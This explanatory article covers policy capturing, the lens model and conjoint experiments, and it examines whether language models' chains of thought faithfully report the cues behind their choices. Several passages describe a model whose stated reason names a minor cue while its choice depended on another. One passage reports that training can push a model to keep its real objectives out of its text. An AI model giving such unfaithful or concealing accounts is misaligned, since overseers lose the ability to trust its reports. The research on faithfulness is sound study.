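# How people and language models weigh information when deciding, and whether their stated reasons match their choices

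## What it means to rely on a cue and to give a faithful reason

People and language models (the programs that produce the text in systems such as ChatGPT) often base a decision on several pieces of information. For example, a physician estimates a patient's survival from features of a biopsy slide, and a chatbot recommends one of two products based on their prices and ratings. Researchers study how much each piece of information influenced the decision, and whether the decider's stated reason matches those influences. Psychologists began studying these questions in people in the 1950s. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, trace this work to a 1955 paper in which the psychologist Kenneth Hammond proposed treating the clinician as an instrument that a statistical model could describe. Most of the work on language models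 dates from 2025 and 2026.

Suppose Mara is choosing a flat near her new office and asks a language model to choose one too. Alder Street costs £900 a month and is 20 minutes from the office. Birch Street costs £1,100 and is 40 minutes away. Mara picks Alder Street because it is cheaper, and says so. The model also picks Alder Street, and its output gives the lower rent as the reason, but its choice depended mainly on the shorter journey.

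A scoring rule for each decider, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. Mara gives a flat 3 points for every £100 off the monthly rent and 1 point for every 10 minutes off the journey. The model gives 1 point for the same saving in rent and 3 for the same saving in time. Each chooses the flat with more points. The table adds a second pair, Cedar Street and Dock Street, in which the cheaper flat is farther away. A positive score means the decider chooses the first flat of the pair.

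| Pair | Rent of the first flat | Journey from the first flat | Mara's score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder or Birch | £200 cheaper | 20 minutes shorter | 6 + 2 = 8 | 2 + 6 = 8 |
| Cedar or Dock | £200 cheaper | 20 minutes longer | 6 − 2 = 4 | 2 − 6 = −4 |

On Alder and Birch the two deciders arrive at the same total by different routes. On Cedar and Dock they part.

### Cues, weights and policies

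A *cue* is a piece of information in a case that may affect the decision, such as the rent or the journey time. It is called an attribute in conjoint studies, which are survey experiments where people choose between described options. A *cue weight* is how much a change in one cue shifts the decision when the other cues stay fixed. The full set of weights, estimated over many cases, is the *decision policy*. Mara's policy has a weight of 3 for rent and 1 for journey time.

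A cue's weight differs from its correlation with a person's choices. If the cheap flats in a town are near the office, Mara's choices will correlate with journey time even if she never looks at it. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* (1982) argues for using the raw regression weight, the expected change in a rating when one cue changes by one unit, because it should stay the same when the correlations among the cues change. Its experiment estimated the policies of 14 people under three patterns of correlation. The raw weights did not change significantly, but the simple correlations and the standardised weights did. Fourteen people is a small sample for showing that something stays constant, though the argument for the measure does not rest on the sample alone. A drawback of raw weights is that they depend on the units, so saying that rent matters more to Mara than the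 journey requires deciding that £100 and 10 minutes are comparable steps.

The *revealed importance* of a cue is its importance as inferred from choices, usually by fitting a regression to many of them. Its *stated importance* is how important the decider says or rates it to be. In a study of bail decisions that Dhami and Mumpower describe, Dhami and Ayton gave 81 British judges 41 hypothetical cases, each described by nine cues such as the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's community ties. The judges decided every case, which gives the revealed importance of each cue, and then ranked the cues by how much importance they had attached to them, which gives the stated importance.

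A cue's weight alone does not show how much it contributes to a single choice, since a heavily weighted cue contributes nothing when the options are equal on it. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, therefore multiply each cue's weight by the difference between the two options on that cue. The "revealed driver" is their term for the cue that pushes hardest towards the option their fitted model predicts. They compare it with the cue that the language model names as most important. In the flat example, the journey supplies 6 of the model's 8 points for Alder Street and the rent supplies 2, so the journey is the revealed driver, while the named cue is the rent. Freedman and Toni describe the fitted weights as a reconstruction from behaviour, made without direct access to what happened inside the language model.

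A *counterfactual test* changes one cue, holds the rest fixed and checks whether the decision changes. It gives the most direct evidence on a single choice, but it is easy to misread. If the rent of Alder Street rises by £200, so that both flats cost the same, Mara still chooses it, by 2 points instead of 8. The rent difference had supplied most of her score, but removing it doesn't change her choice because the journey also favours Alder Street. If the rent rises by £600 instead, she switches to Birch Street, while the model stays with Alder Street. Changing a cue with a large weight may therefore leave a given choice unchanged, which is one reason to estimate weights over many cases.

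### How a language model produces a reason and an answer

A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). The software selects a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A *chain of thought* is the reasoning that the model writes in this way before its answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) describe a two-step process in which the model first generates a chain of thought *c* from a prompt *x*, then generates the answer from both *x* and *c*. Because the model still has the prompt at the second step, a cue such as the journey time can influence the answer through the written reasoning, directly from the prompt, or both.

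A model may write a chain of thought because the user tells it to think step by step, or because its developers trained it to, with examples of step-by-step reasoning or with rewards. Models trained to write out extended reasoning before they answer are usually called *reasoning models*. Whether a model counts as one can also depend on its settings. Freedman and Toni compared models with "thinking" on and off. They changed a reasoning-effort parameter for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, switched a mode on or off for Qwen3-14B, and used two separately trained versions of Ministral-3-14B.

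A *rationale* is any reason given for a decision, whether before or after it. The order matters for a language model because, when a user asks for a reason after the answer, the model generates the reason from text that already includes the answer. It can then easily produce a rationale that fits the answer, whatever led to that answer.

### Same answers, same weights, true reports

We can ask three separate questions about Mara and the model: whether they give the same answers, whether they weigh the cues alike, and whether each reports its own weights correctly. We can easily mistake evidence on one question for evidence on the others.

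Alder Street is a case of agreement in answers alone. The weights differ, and the model's report is wrong.

Two deciders can also have the same weights and make different choices. Suppose that Mara's brother Tom has exactly her policy, and that both consider a flat that is £100 cheaper than its rival but 30 minutes further out. The price and the distance count for 3 points each, so the flats tie, and a passing mood leads her to take one and him to take the other. Both then give the balcony as their reason, though it has never affected any of their other choices. A language model can also choose differently on two runs when the options are nearly tied, because the software usually selects tokens with some randomness.

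Finally, two deciders can both report their reasons truly even when they differ in their answers and their weights. Suppose Mara takes Cedar Street and correctly names the rent as her reason, while the model takes Dock Street and its output, this time, correctly names the journey.

Psychologists encountered the first two situations long before language models existed. Dhami and Mumpower describe *false agreement*, in which people with different policies reach similar judgments because the cues are highly correlated, and *false disagreement*, in which people who agree in principle differ in practice because they apply their policies inconsistently. The effect of inconsistency can be large. In experiments on conflict by Hammond and his colleague Berndt Brehmer, two people with conflicting policies worked through a series of cases. They judged each case separately, discussed it until they had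 a joint answer, revised their own judgments in private and then saw the correct solution. Over the trials their policies grew more alike, but their judgments still differed because each person applied the revised policy less consistently than the old one. This inconsistency accounted for more of the conflict than the differences in policy did, so a count of disagreements alone would not have shown that the weights were converging.

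### Faithful, plausible and merely mentioned

We need a standard for judging whether a reported reason is correct. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation *plausible* if people find it convincing and *faithful* if it accurately reflects the process that led to the decision. "The rent is lower" is a plausible reason for taking Alder Street no matter who gives it, but it is faithful only when Mara gives it.

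Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgments of an explanation's quality. A person who already understood how the model decided would not need the explanation, and a person who does not understand can only judge how convincing it looks. An explanation's usefulness is also weak evidence that it is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would do better at their task, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model decided.

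The fullest definition for chains of thought comes from Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. On their account an explanation is faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate to one another in guiding the decision. They break this down into four requirements:

- Causal relevance: the steps matter to the conclusion. If one can replace a step with its negation and get the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
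- Causal dependence: the conclusion really follows from the stated reasoning, and not from some other factor that the reasoning covers up.
- Completeness: the explanation discloses every critical causal factor.
- Soundness: the reasoning meets the proper standards, such as logic or the law.

Barez and colleagues say that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can itself reason badly, but they then call all four requirements, including soundness, jointly necessary. The first position is more useful here, because a report of a bad argument can still be accurate.

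Three reasons the model might give for choosing Alder Street show how demanding the definition is. "It is cheaper" mentions a real but minor factor and omits the major one. "It is cheaper and closer" mentions both without indicating which mattered more, so a reader could easily take the rent to be the main consideration. "It is closer, and the lower rent helped a little" satisfies the definition. All three would pass a test that checked only whether the output mentions the rent.

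Many published claims that chains of thought are unfaithful rest on a test of that narrower kind. Researchers plant a hint in the prompt and, when the hint changes the answer, check whether the reasoning mentions it. Barez and colleagues grant that a high rate of mention proves little, because the other steps may still have no effect on the answer and the reasoning may omit other important factors. But they read a low rate as a sign of unfaithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava dispute this. They argue that a model's computation runs in many components at once and that any account of it in sentences has to compress and select, so failing to mention the hint may show only that the account is incomplete.

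This dispute is partly about definitions, since Barez and colleagues count completeness as part of faithfulness but also allow that a chain of thought need not verbalise every internal computation. The remaining question is how important a cue must be before omitting it counts as a failure. Zaman and Srivastava point out that an observer may be able to reproduce the model's answer from reasoning that never mentions the hint. But such reasoning does not help an observer who wants to know what the answer would have been without the hint, and for that purpose omitting a cue that changed the decision is serious. Omitting a minor cue is not serious, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness comes in degrees and that a perfectly faithful explanation will probably never be found.

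Barez and colleagues give three reasons to ask more of models in use than of people, who also rationalise. In critical fields, people's accounts can be checked against documents and other evidence. Training can push a model to keep its real objectives out of its text. Researchers may also inspect a model's internal activity in ways that law and morality forbid with a person's thoughts. But a faithful reason still means the same thing for people and models, as in the flat example.

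Another confusion arises when a model explains a person's decision instead of its own. Wang (2026) notes in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that a model's reasoning may faithfully reflect how the model predicted Mara's choice and still be wrong about why Mara made it.

### When the cues come apart

In everyday use, false agreement can go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose that Mara's office stands in a cheap district on the edge of town, so that flats near it tend to be cheap. Suppose also that rents typically vary by about £100 and journeys by about 10 minutes, and write *r* for the correlation between cheapness and closeness across the flats on offer. With weights of 3 and 1 for Mara and 1 and 3 for the model, the correlation between their scores works out as

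(6 + 10*r*) / (10 + 6*r*).

When *r* is 0.8, the correlation between the two deciders' scores is about 0.95, and they rank flats in almost the same order. Then the firm moves to the city centre, where nearby flats are expensive, and *r* falls to −0.8. The correlation between their scores drops to about −0.38, even though neither decider has changed its weights.

An unfaithful reason makes a model's choice harder to predict. Mara has read many times that the model bases its choices on lower rent, so she expects it to pick Cedar Street, but it picks Dock Street. The stakes are higher in Jacovi and Goldberg's example, where a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a convincing explanation of how the model reached it. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because the judge acts on it, with legal consequences.

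More data of the same kind would not solve the problem. Wang points out that several different rules can fit the same choices, so a good fit does not show which rule produced them. Telling the rules apart requires cases where they lead to different choices. Mara and the model would agree on a thousand pairs like Alder and Birch, where one flat is both cheaper and closer, but a single pair like Cedar and Dock is enough to tell their rules apart.

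## Working out cue weights from choices

A researcher who wants more pairs like Cedar and Dock usually has to construct them. In *policy capturing*, the researcher presents a decider with many cases, records the decisions and estimates the weight of each cue by regression. The method grew out of research on perception. The psychologist Egon Brunswik argued that people have to infer most of what they want to know from cues that are only partly reliable. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026) gives the example of a tourist who estimates a skyscraper's height from its number of floors and the height of nearby buildings. In Brunswik's *lens model*, the cues stand between the world and the judgment. Each cue has one relationship to the true height and another to the tourist's estimate, and the estimate tends to be accurate when the two sets of relationships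 match.

Hammond applied the lens model to clinicians in a 1955 paper. Dhami and Mumpower describe two studies by his students that illustrate this. In one, 10 clinicians estimated the IQ of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. Hammond fitted a regression on four cues to each clinician's estimates and another to the patients' measured IQs. He found that some clinicians relied on cues that had little to do with IQ, while others neglected useful ones. In the other study, clinicians judged how patients would respond to surgical anaesthesia. There was no record of the right answers, so Hammond compared a medic's regression with a psychologist's. Most later work on policy capturing also does without a right answer. The same approach suits Mara and the language model, since there is no correct choice of flat to compare theirs with.

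### Estimating one decider's weights

Suppose a researcher wants to know how Mara weighs rent, journey time and floor area. The researcher first has to decide which cues to include, and Dhami and Mumpower list observation, past case records and interviews with people who do the task as ways to identify them. The researcher then makes up flats in which each cue varies independently of the others. With two rents, two journey times and two sizes, there are eight possible flats, and the cheap ones have the same average journey time and size as the expensive ones. Ten cues with two values each would make 1,024 combinations, so researchers usually draw a random sample when there are many cues.

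Next, each person has to make many decisions. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), a meta-analysis of five decades of lens model studies, found that participants made an average of 88 judgments each. The British bail judges in Dhami and Ayton's study had fewer than five cases per cue, so the estimates of their weights are imprecise. A language model can decide thousands of cases, and the researcher can start a new conversation for each one so that earlier answers do not influence later ones.

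If Mara rates each flat on a scale, linear regression finds the weights *b* that bring a weighted sum as close as possible to her ratings:

rating = *b*₀ + *b*₁·rent + *b*₂·journey + *b*₃·area + error

If she chooses between two flats, logistic regression estimates the probability *p* that she takes the one on the left from the differences (Δ) between them:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁·Δrent + *b*₂·Δjourney + *b*₃·Δarea

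A weight of 0.7 for each £100 off the rent would mean another £100 off roughly doubles the odds that she takes the flat. The constant *b*₀ captures any habit of taking the left-hand option. It is useful for language models because the order of the options can affect their answers.

Weights fitted to a set of decisions will match that set partly by luck, so the researcher has to test them on decisions not used in the fitting. Hammond fitted a regression to each clinician's judgments of 39 patients and used it to predict their judgments of the other 39. The median correlation between prediction and judgment was 0.85. For choices, the equivalent test compares the share of new choices the regression predicts correctly with the share predicted correctly by always guessing the more common answer.

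Passing this test does not prove that the weights are right, because quite different weights can give similar predictions. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, Dawes gave equal weight to applicants' test scores, grades and a measure of selectivity. The total correlated 0.48 with faculty's later ratings of the students, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's judgments. It also predicted the ratings better than weights fitted on half of the sample did. Dawes was predicting how students would do, but the same thing happens when a regression predicts a decider's choices. With three independent cues on the same scale, a score with weights of 3, 2 and 1 correlates at 0.93 with a score that weights them all equally.

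### Three cues, eight cases

A smaller example shows how much the choice of cases matters. Suppose a diner and a language model each decide whether to accept a restaurant based on its reviews, price and distance. Each cue counts for the restaurant (+1) or against it (−1). The diner gives the three cues weights of 2, 1 and 0, in that order, while the model gives each a weight of 1. Each accepts the restaurant if the weighted sum is positive.

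| Reviews | Price | Distance | Diner's score | Language model's score | Same choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 3 | 3 | yes |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | 3 | 1 | yes |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | no |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 1 | no |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | yes |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −3 | −1 | yes |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −3 | yes |

They agree in 6 of the 8 cases. To compare the weights themselves, we can treat each set as an arrow and take the cosine of the angle between the two. The *cosine similarity* of weights *a* and *b* is the sum of the products *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ divided by the lengths of the two arrows:

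(2·1 + 1·1 + 0·1) / (√5 · √3) = 0.77

A cosine of 1 means the weights are in the same proportions, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are exactly opposed. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, use this measure to compare language models with a court and a bank.

Suppose the data come from a town where every restaurant with good reviews is also cheap or close, and every one with bad reviews is expensive or far away. The two cases where the diner and the language model would disagree never occur, so they make identical choices. A regression on the remaining six cases puts all the weight on reviews for both deciders and fits both perfectly. It would also pass the test on new cases from the same town. Nobody would notice that the language model gives price and distance as much weight as reviews until it rejected a well-reviewed restaurant that was both expensive and far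 away.

Even with all eight cases, yes-or-no choices don't fully reveal the diner's policy. Reviews always outweigh price for the diner, so someone with weights of (1, 0, 0) would make the same choices. A linear regression on the choices gives price a weight of zero, and the cosine between the two deciders is 0.58 instead of 0.77. The researcher could recover the missing weight by asking for ratings, or by adding restaurants with middling reviews, where price can change the decision. Occasional slips by the diner also help, because they will be more common at a score of 1 than at a score of 3, and logistic regression can use that difference to estimate the weight on price.

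### Randomized conjoint experiments

Political scientists use a closely related survey method called a *randomized conjoint experiment*. A computer draws the attributes of two profiles at random, a respondent chooses between them, and the procedure repeats with new profiles. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, worked out what researchers can infer from such choices even if people do not add up weighted cues. In one application, Americans chose which of two immigrants to admit to the United States based on attributes such as education, profession and language skills.

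Their central quantity is the *average marginal component effect*, or AMCE. It is the change in the probability of choosing a profile when one attribute takes one value instead of another, averaged over respondents and over the random values of the profile's other attributes and all of the rival profile's attributes. If respondents choose 62% of the flats that cost £900 and 38% of those that cost £1,100, the AMCE of the lower rent is 0.24. Subtracting one percentage from the other is enough because the computer assigned the rents at random, so flats at the two rents have, on average, the same journeys, sizes and competitors. The estimate assumes that neither a respondent's earlier choices nor a profile's position on the screen affects the current choice.

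Policy capturing usually collects many decisions from each of a few people, while a conjoint experiment usually collects a few decisions from each of many people. The average marginal component effect (AMCE) is therefore an average over a population, and it can hide disagreement. Suppose 60% of respondents mildly like ground-floor flats, with an effect of +0.1 on their choices, and 40% hate them, with an effect of −0.8. The AMCE is then −0.26, even though most respondents prefer the ground floor.

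An AMCE also depends on the other attributes in the experiment. In the restaurant example, good reviews raise the diner's probability of accepting from 0 to 1, an AMCE of 1, while price and distance have AMCEs of zero. For the language model, each of the three cues has an AMCE of 0.5, because a cue changes the model's choice only when the other two point in different directions, which happens half the time. If the designers added restaurants with middling reviews, the diner's AMCE for price would rise above zero, even though the diner would still decide in the same way. An AMCE measures how much a cue changes choices in a particular mix of cases, so researchers comparing people with a language model should give both the same mix.

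### Splitting agreement into its parts

Estimates of both deciders' weights make it possible to ask why their decisions agree or disagree. In 1964 Hammond and colleagues, and also Tucker, published an equation for this:

agreement = *G*·*R*₁·*R*₂ + *C*·√(1 − *R*₁²)·√(1 − *R*₂²)

- Agreement is the correlation between the two deciders' judgments of the same cases.
- *R*₁ is the correlation between one decider's judgments and the predictions of the regression fitted to them. *R*₂ is the same for the other decider.
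- *G* is the correlation between the two regressions' predictions. It is high when the deciders weigh the cues in similar proportions.
- *C* is the correlation between the parts of the judgments that the two regressions fail to predict.

The equation follows from how regression splits each judgment into a predicted part and a remainder that is uncorrelated with every cue in the regression. If both regressions use the same cues and cases, each decider's remainder is also uncorrelated with the other's predicted part. The judgments can then correlate only through the two predicted parts or through the two remainders. When we scale the judgments to a standard deviation of 1, the predicted part has a standard deviation of *R* and the remainder has one of √(1 − *R*²), which gives the two terms of the equation.

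Hammond and his colleagues used the true state of the world as one of the two sides. *R*₂ then measured how well the cues predicted the world, and agreement, which they called achievement, was the judge's accuracy. The derivation still holds if neither side is the truth, so a second judge can replace the world. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) includes a study that compared 13 physicians' ratings of the severity of heart failure with those of one other physician. The correlation was 0.62. We can compare a person with a language model in the same way.

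Suppose a person and a language model agree at 0.68, with *C* at zero and the language model's *R* at 0.96. Their weights could be nearly the same (*G* = 0.95) but the person erratic (*R* = 0.75), or the person could be steady (*R* = 0.95) but weigh the cues differently (*G* = 0.75). Changing the language model's weights could increase agreement a lot in the second case, but hardly at all in the first.

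*C* matters when both deciders respond to something the researcher left out. If the flats came with photographs and both deciders preferred bright rooms, their remainders would be correlated. If *G* is 0.9, the two *R*s are 0.8 and 0.9, and *C* is 0.5, shared weights contribute 0.65 to the agreement and the photographs add 0.13.

When the cues are independent and on the same scale, *G* for the deciders' scores equals the cosine of their weights, which is 0.77 for the diner and the language model. When the cues are correlated, the two measures can differ. The correlation between Mara's scores and the language model's in the previous section was a value of *G*, and it fell below zero when her firm moved, while the cosine of their weights stayed at 0.6. *G* therefore describes how similarly two deciders will behave in a particular environment, while the cosine compares their policies.

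*R* is often called consistency, but a decider can be perfectly consistent and still have an *R* below 1. The diner and the language model both follow their rules without error. The diner's choices have an *R* of 1, but the language model's have an *R* of only 0.87, because a straight-line regression can't exactly reproduce a majority vote of three cues. Deciders can also have a low *R* because they steadily rely on a cue that the researcher omitted. To measure inconsistency separately, the researcher needs to present some cases twice. Levi did this with nine nuclear medicine physicians, using 280 patient cases and 60 replications, in a study listed by Kaufmann and colleagues.

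### How well the equation describes human judges

Karelaia and Hogarth collected the terms of the equation from 78 papers covering 259 task environments, meaning particular judgment tasks under particular conditions. In these studies one side was always the true outcome. The averages were:

| Term | Average |
|---|---|
| Achievement (agreement with the true outcome) | 0.55 |
| *G* | 0.81 |
| *R* for the judges | 0.80 |
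| *R* for the environment | 0.79 |
| *C* | 0.05 |

These figures come from their working paper. The published article, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 environments from 86 papers, so its averages may differ slightly, but it also reports fairly high average achievement.

A weighted sum thus describes most people's judgments well, but people apply their own weights inconsistently, which makes their judgments less accurate. Multiplying *G* by the environment's *R* gives the accuracy a judge would have by applying the same weights consistently. This averaged 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the judges themselves. Goldberg reports the same pattern in *Man vs Model of Man*, where regressions built on a small set of diagnostic cases were generally more accurate on new cases than the clinicians whose judgments they modelled. If the part the regression leaves out were mostly hidden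 skill, removing it would have made the judgments worse.

Many of the studies in the meta-analysis gave people practice, which raises the average. *G* was 0.85 in tasks with repeated learning trials and 0.70 in the others, and achievement was 0.60 and 0.44 respectively. Kaufmann and colleagues excluded studies in which judges received feedback. They found an average achievement of 0.39, or 0.45 after correcting for measurement error and other flaws, and an average *G* of 0.63. These lower numbers are the better guide to someone like Mara, who will never find out how the other flat would have turned out. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, *G* also varied with the number of cues, averaging 0.71 with more than three and 0.88 with fewer.

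Karelaia and Hogarth left out studies in which other people's judgments were the standard, so their averages do not measure how similarly two people weigh cues. Their figure for consistency is still useful for comparing a person with a language model. If the person has an *R* of 0.80 and the model has an *R* of 0.95, their judgments will correlate at only 0.76 when *C* is zero, even if their weights are identical. A researcher who expected perfect agreement would wrongly look for a difference in weights.

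### Correlated, omitted and interacting cues

Correlation between cues makes each weight harder to estimate. When two cues correlate at 0.9, the variance of each estimated weight is about five times as large as it would be with independent cues. Adding cases helps, but researchers who control the cases can get the same precision with fewer of them by varying the cues independently.

Brunswik would have objected to that remedy because he wanted researchers to sample cases from the environment in which people normally make the judgment, an approach he called *representative design*. Varying the cues independently can produce a huge flat in the city centre for £300 a month, which Mara may treat as a fraud instead of weighing its cues in her usual way. Hammond and colleagues followed Brunswik more closely in a study where 21 highway engineers judged the safety of 40 highways on 10 cues, most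 taken from highway records. The drawback of using realistic cases is that the cues keep their natural correlations.

Artificial presentation can also change how people use the cues. In *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses’ risk assessment judgements*, nurses judged patients both from written cases and in physical simulations. In the simulations, their use of the cues matched the true relationships less closely, though it was no less consistent. Weights estimated from written cases may therefore not apply on the ward. A sensible compromise is to estimate the weights from cases with independent cues, then test them on a sample of real cases.

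An omitted cue distorts the estimated weights most when it correlates with an included cue, because the included cue's estimate then absorbs part of the omitted cue's weight. In the town where cheapness and closeness correlate at 0.8, Mara's weights for rent and journey are (3, 1) and the language model's are (1, 3). If the researcher forgets to record the journey, Mara's estimated weight for rent is 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.8 and the language model's is 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4. They appear to give rent almost equal weight, when Mara actually gives it three times as much. Varying the rent at random would prevent this, since a random rent can't correlate with anything the researcher left out.

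Karelaia and Hogarth found that *C* averaged 0.03 in studies where the experimenter gave judges the cue values and 0.13 in studies where judges had to work out the values themselves. They suggest that judges in the second group of studies relied on information the investigators had not included.

Cues can also interact, so that the effect of one depends on the value of another. A long journey might bother Mara only when the rent is high. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, proposed adding the products of cues to the regression, so a rent × journey term would capture this. With ten cues, this adds 45 weights to estimate, one for each pair. For decades researchers found few interactions in clinicians' judgments. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* attributes this to a lack of good nonlinear models, and reanalyses an old set of psychiatric judgments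 with a model that accounts for how scattered the cues in a patient's profile are. That model fitted better than the linear one, so the earlier failures to find interactions are weak evidence that none existed.

However, choices can show an interaction even when the policy has none. In the restaurant example, the language model's score is a simple sum, but a linear regression on its choices fits exactly only when we include the product of all three cues. The cut-off between accepting and rejecting creates this interaction.

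### Weights from deciders who differ in noise

Suppose Mara's brother Tom has the same policy as Mara but is twice as erratic. If logistic regression gives Mara weights of 3 for rent and 1 for the journey, it gives Tom 1.5 and 0.5, because it estimates each weight relative to the amount of noise in the choices. Tom therefore appears to care half as much about both rent and the journey. The same problem arises when we compare a person with a language model, which may be much more or much less erratic. There are several ways to correct for the difference in noise.

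A ratio of two weights is the easiest to interpret, because the noise cancels. Ten minutes off the journey are worth about £33 a month to both Mara and Tom, but £300 a month to the language model in the flat example. A ratio becomes unstable when its denominator is close to zero, because a small error in the denominator then changes the result enormously.

Cosine similarity uses all the weights at once, and it is 1 for Mara and Tom. Like the raw weights, it depends on the units in which the researcher measures the cues. It also tends to fall when the weights are imprecise, because random errors make the two sets of weights differ in direction even when the true policies are identical. To check for this, the researcher can split a single decider's cases in half, estimate the weights from each half and take the cosine between them. If Mara's two halves have a cosine of only 0.85, a cosine of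 0.8 between her and the language model is weak evidence of a difference.

Shares express each weight as a fraction of the total. Hoffman pointed out that ordinary standardised weights are not comparable between judges whose regressions fit unequally well, and he proposed a relative weight that is:

share of a cue = (its standardised weight × its correlation with the judgments) / *R*²

The shares add up to 1. Hoffman used an example with two cues to show why the correlation belongs in the formula. One cue correlates at 0.4 with the judgments, the other at zero, and the two cues correlate at 0.707 with each other. Regression gives them weights of 0.80 and −0.57. The second cue would get the same weight even if the judge had never seen it, but Hoffman's formula gives it a share of zero. However, a share can be negative if a cue's weight and its correlation with the judgments have opposite signs.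 With independent cues, the shares also depend on the squares of the weights, so the diner's weights of 2 and 1 become 80% and 20%, where many readers would expect 67% and 33%.

### The paramorphic objection

The oldest objection to policy capturing is that a regression can predict a judge's decisions without resembling the way the judge makes them. Hoffman called such descriptions *paramorphic*, and by a "mental process" he meant only a mathematical relationship between the information and the judgments. Hammond and his colleagues went further in 1964 and called clinicians' inferences nearly identical to multiple regression in both function and content. Dhami and Mumpower report that Hammond later regretted emphasizing regression so much, which the lens model does not require.

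The restaurant example shows why a good fit does not prove the stronger claim. Suppose another diner adds up the scores using weights of (4, 2, 1). A friend decides on the reviews alone, turns to the price only if the reviews are neutral, and considers the distance only if the price is neutral too. The friend never adds anything up, yet the two always make the same choice, because each weight is larger than all the smaller ones together. Psychologists call this kind of rule *take-the-best*. According to Scholten and colleagues, experiments by Bröder found that most people used it only in restricted conditions, such as when looking up each cue had a cost, and otherwise weighed and added the cues. Scholten and colleagues also object that using a single set of weights for all cases ignores learning. Their model uses response times as well as choices, and it allows people to become more sensitive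 to the useful cues with experience.

The best reply to the objection is to run counterfactual tests and see whether the regression predicts their results. Hoffman raised the case of a judge who estimates students' intelligence from their school ratings and their fathers' IQs, two cues that are highly correlated. A regression that omits the school ratings could give weight to the fathers' IQs even if the judge ignored them. To check, the researcher can delete the fathers' IQs from the files and ask for new judgments. If the judge had ignored them, the answers will stay the same, contrary to the regression's prediction. If the judgments shift by about as much as the estimated weight predicts, the judge does depend on that cue.

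This test shows which cues a decision depends on, but not the steps used to reach it. If we delete the reviews, the diner who adds and the friend who uses take-the-best will both go by the price, so their choices still match. Deleting a cue may also introduce a new one, since a diner could suspect that a restaurant with no listed price is expensive. Replacing the price with an average one avoids that problem.

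The test is easier to run on a language model than on a person. Mara may remember the flat she saw a minute ago and try to be consistent, but a researcher can give a language model each version in a separate conversation. Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread* that researchers can also examine a language model's use of cues in its internal states, whereas they can only infer a person's use of cues from the person's judgments.

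## What people's explanations show about their decisions

Social scientists have also long asked people to explain their decisions, such as why they like a candidate or chose a detergent. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often cannot observe the mental processes behind such choices, and instead infer their reasons from shared beliefs about what usually matters. In their example, a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He may have reasoned that people generally enjoy parties when they like the guests, and checked only that his worst enemies were not there, so anyone who knew the guest list could have given the same answer.

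Nisbett and Wilson call these shared beliefs *causal theories*. Some are explicit rules, such as stopping when the light changes. Others come from experience, or from a sense that a certain cause and effect go together. Causal theories are often right, so people's reports based on them can be right too. Nisbett and Wilson predict that people will report an influence correctly when they noticed it and expect that kind of thing to matter, and incorrectly when it seems an unlikely cause.

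### Stockings and job applicants

The best-known evidence in "Telling More Than We Can Know" came by accident, from a study in which Nisbett and Wilson were trying to influence shoppers with the smell of clothes. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality, and why. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

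The stocking experiment shows that people missed an influence, but not where their answers came from. To investigate that, Nisbett and Wilson used other experiments, which compared participants with observers who had only heard a description of the situation. In the most detailed one, by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a file on an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five facts: whether the file described her as attractive, whether she had an excellent academic record, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each fact had affected each rating. Observers, who saw no file, answered questions such as how much they would like someone if they knew she was attractive.

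The table gives the correlations across the five facts.

| Quality rated | Participants' reports with the true effects | Participants' reports with observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants and observers both correctly identified what had affected the participants' ratings of intelligence, and the observers' predictions correlated at 0.98 with the true effects. Most people know that a good academic record suggests intelligence. Participants were wrong about what had affected their ratings of the other three qualities, and observers made much the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

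That standard is sensible, but this experiment is a weak test of it. Each correlation was calculated from only five averages. Each woman also read only one version of the file, so the experimenters knew how much the coffee changed the average rating, but not whether it affected any particular woman. A woman who said it hadn't mattered to her may have been right.

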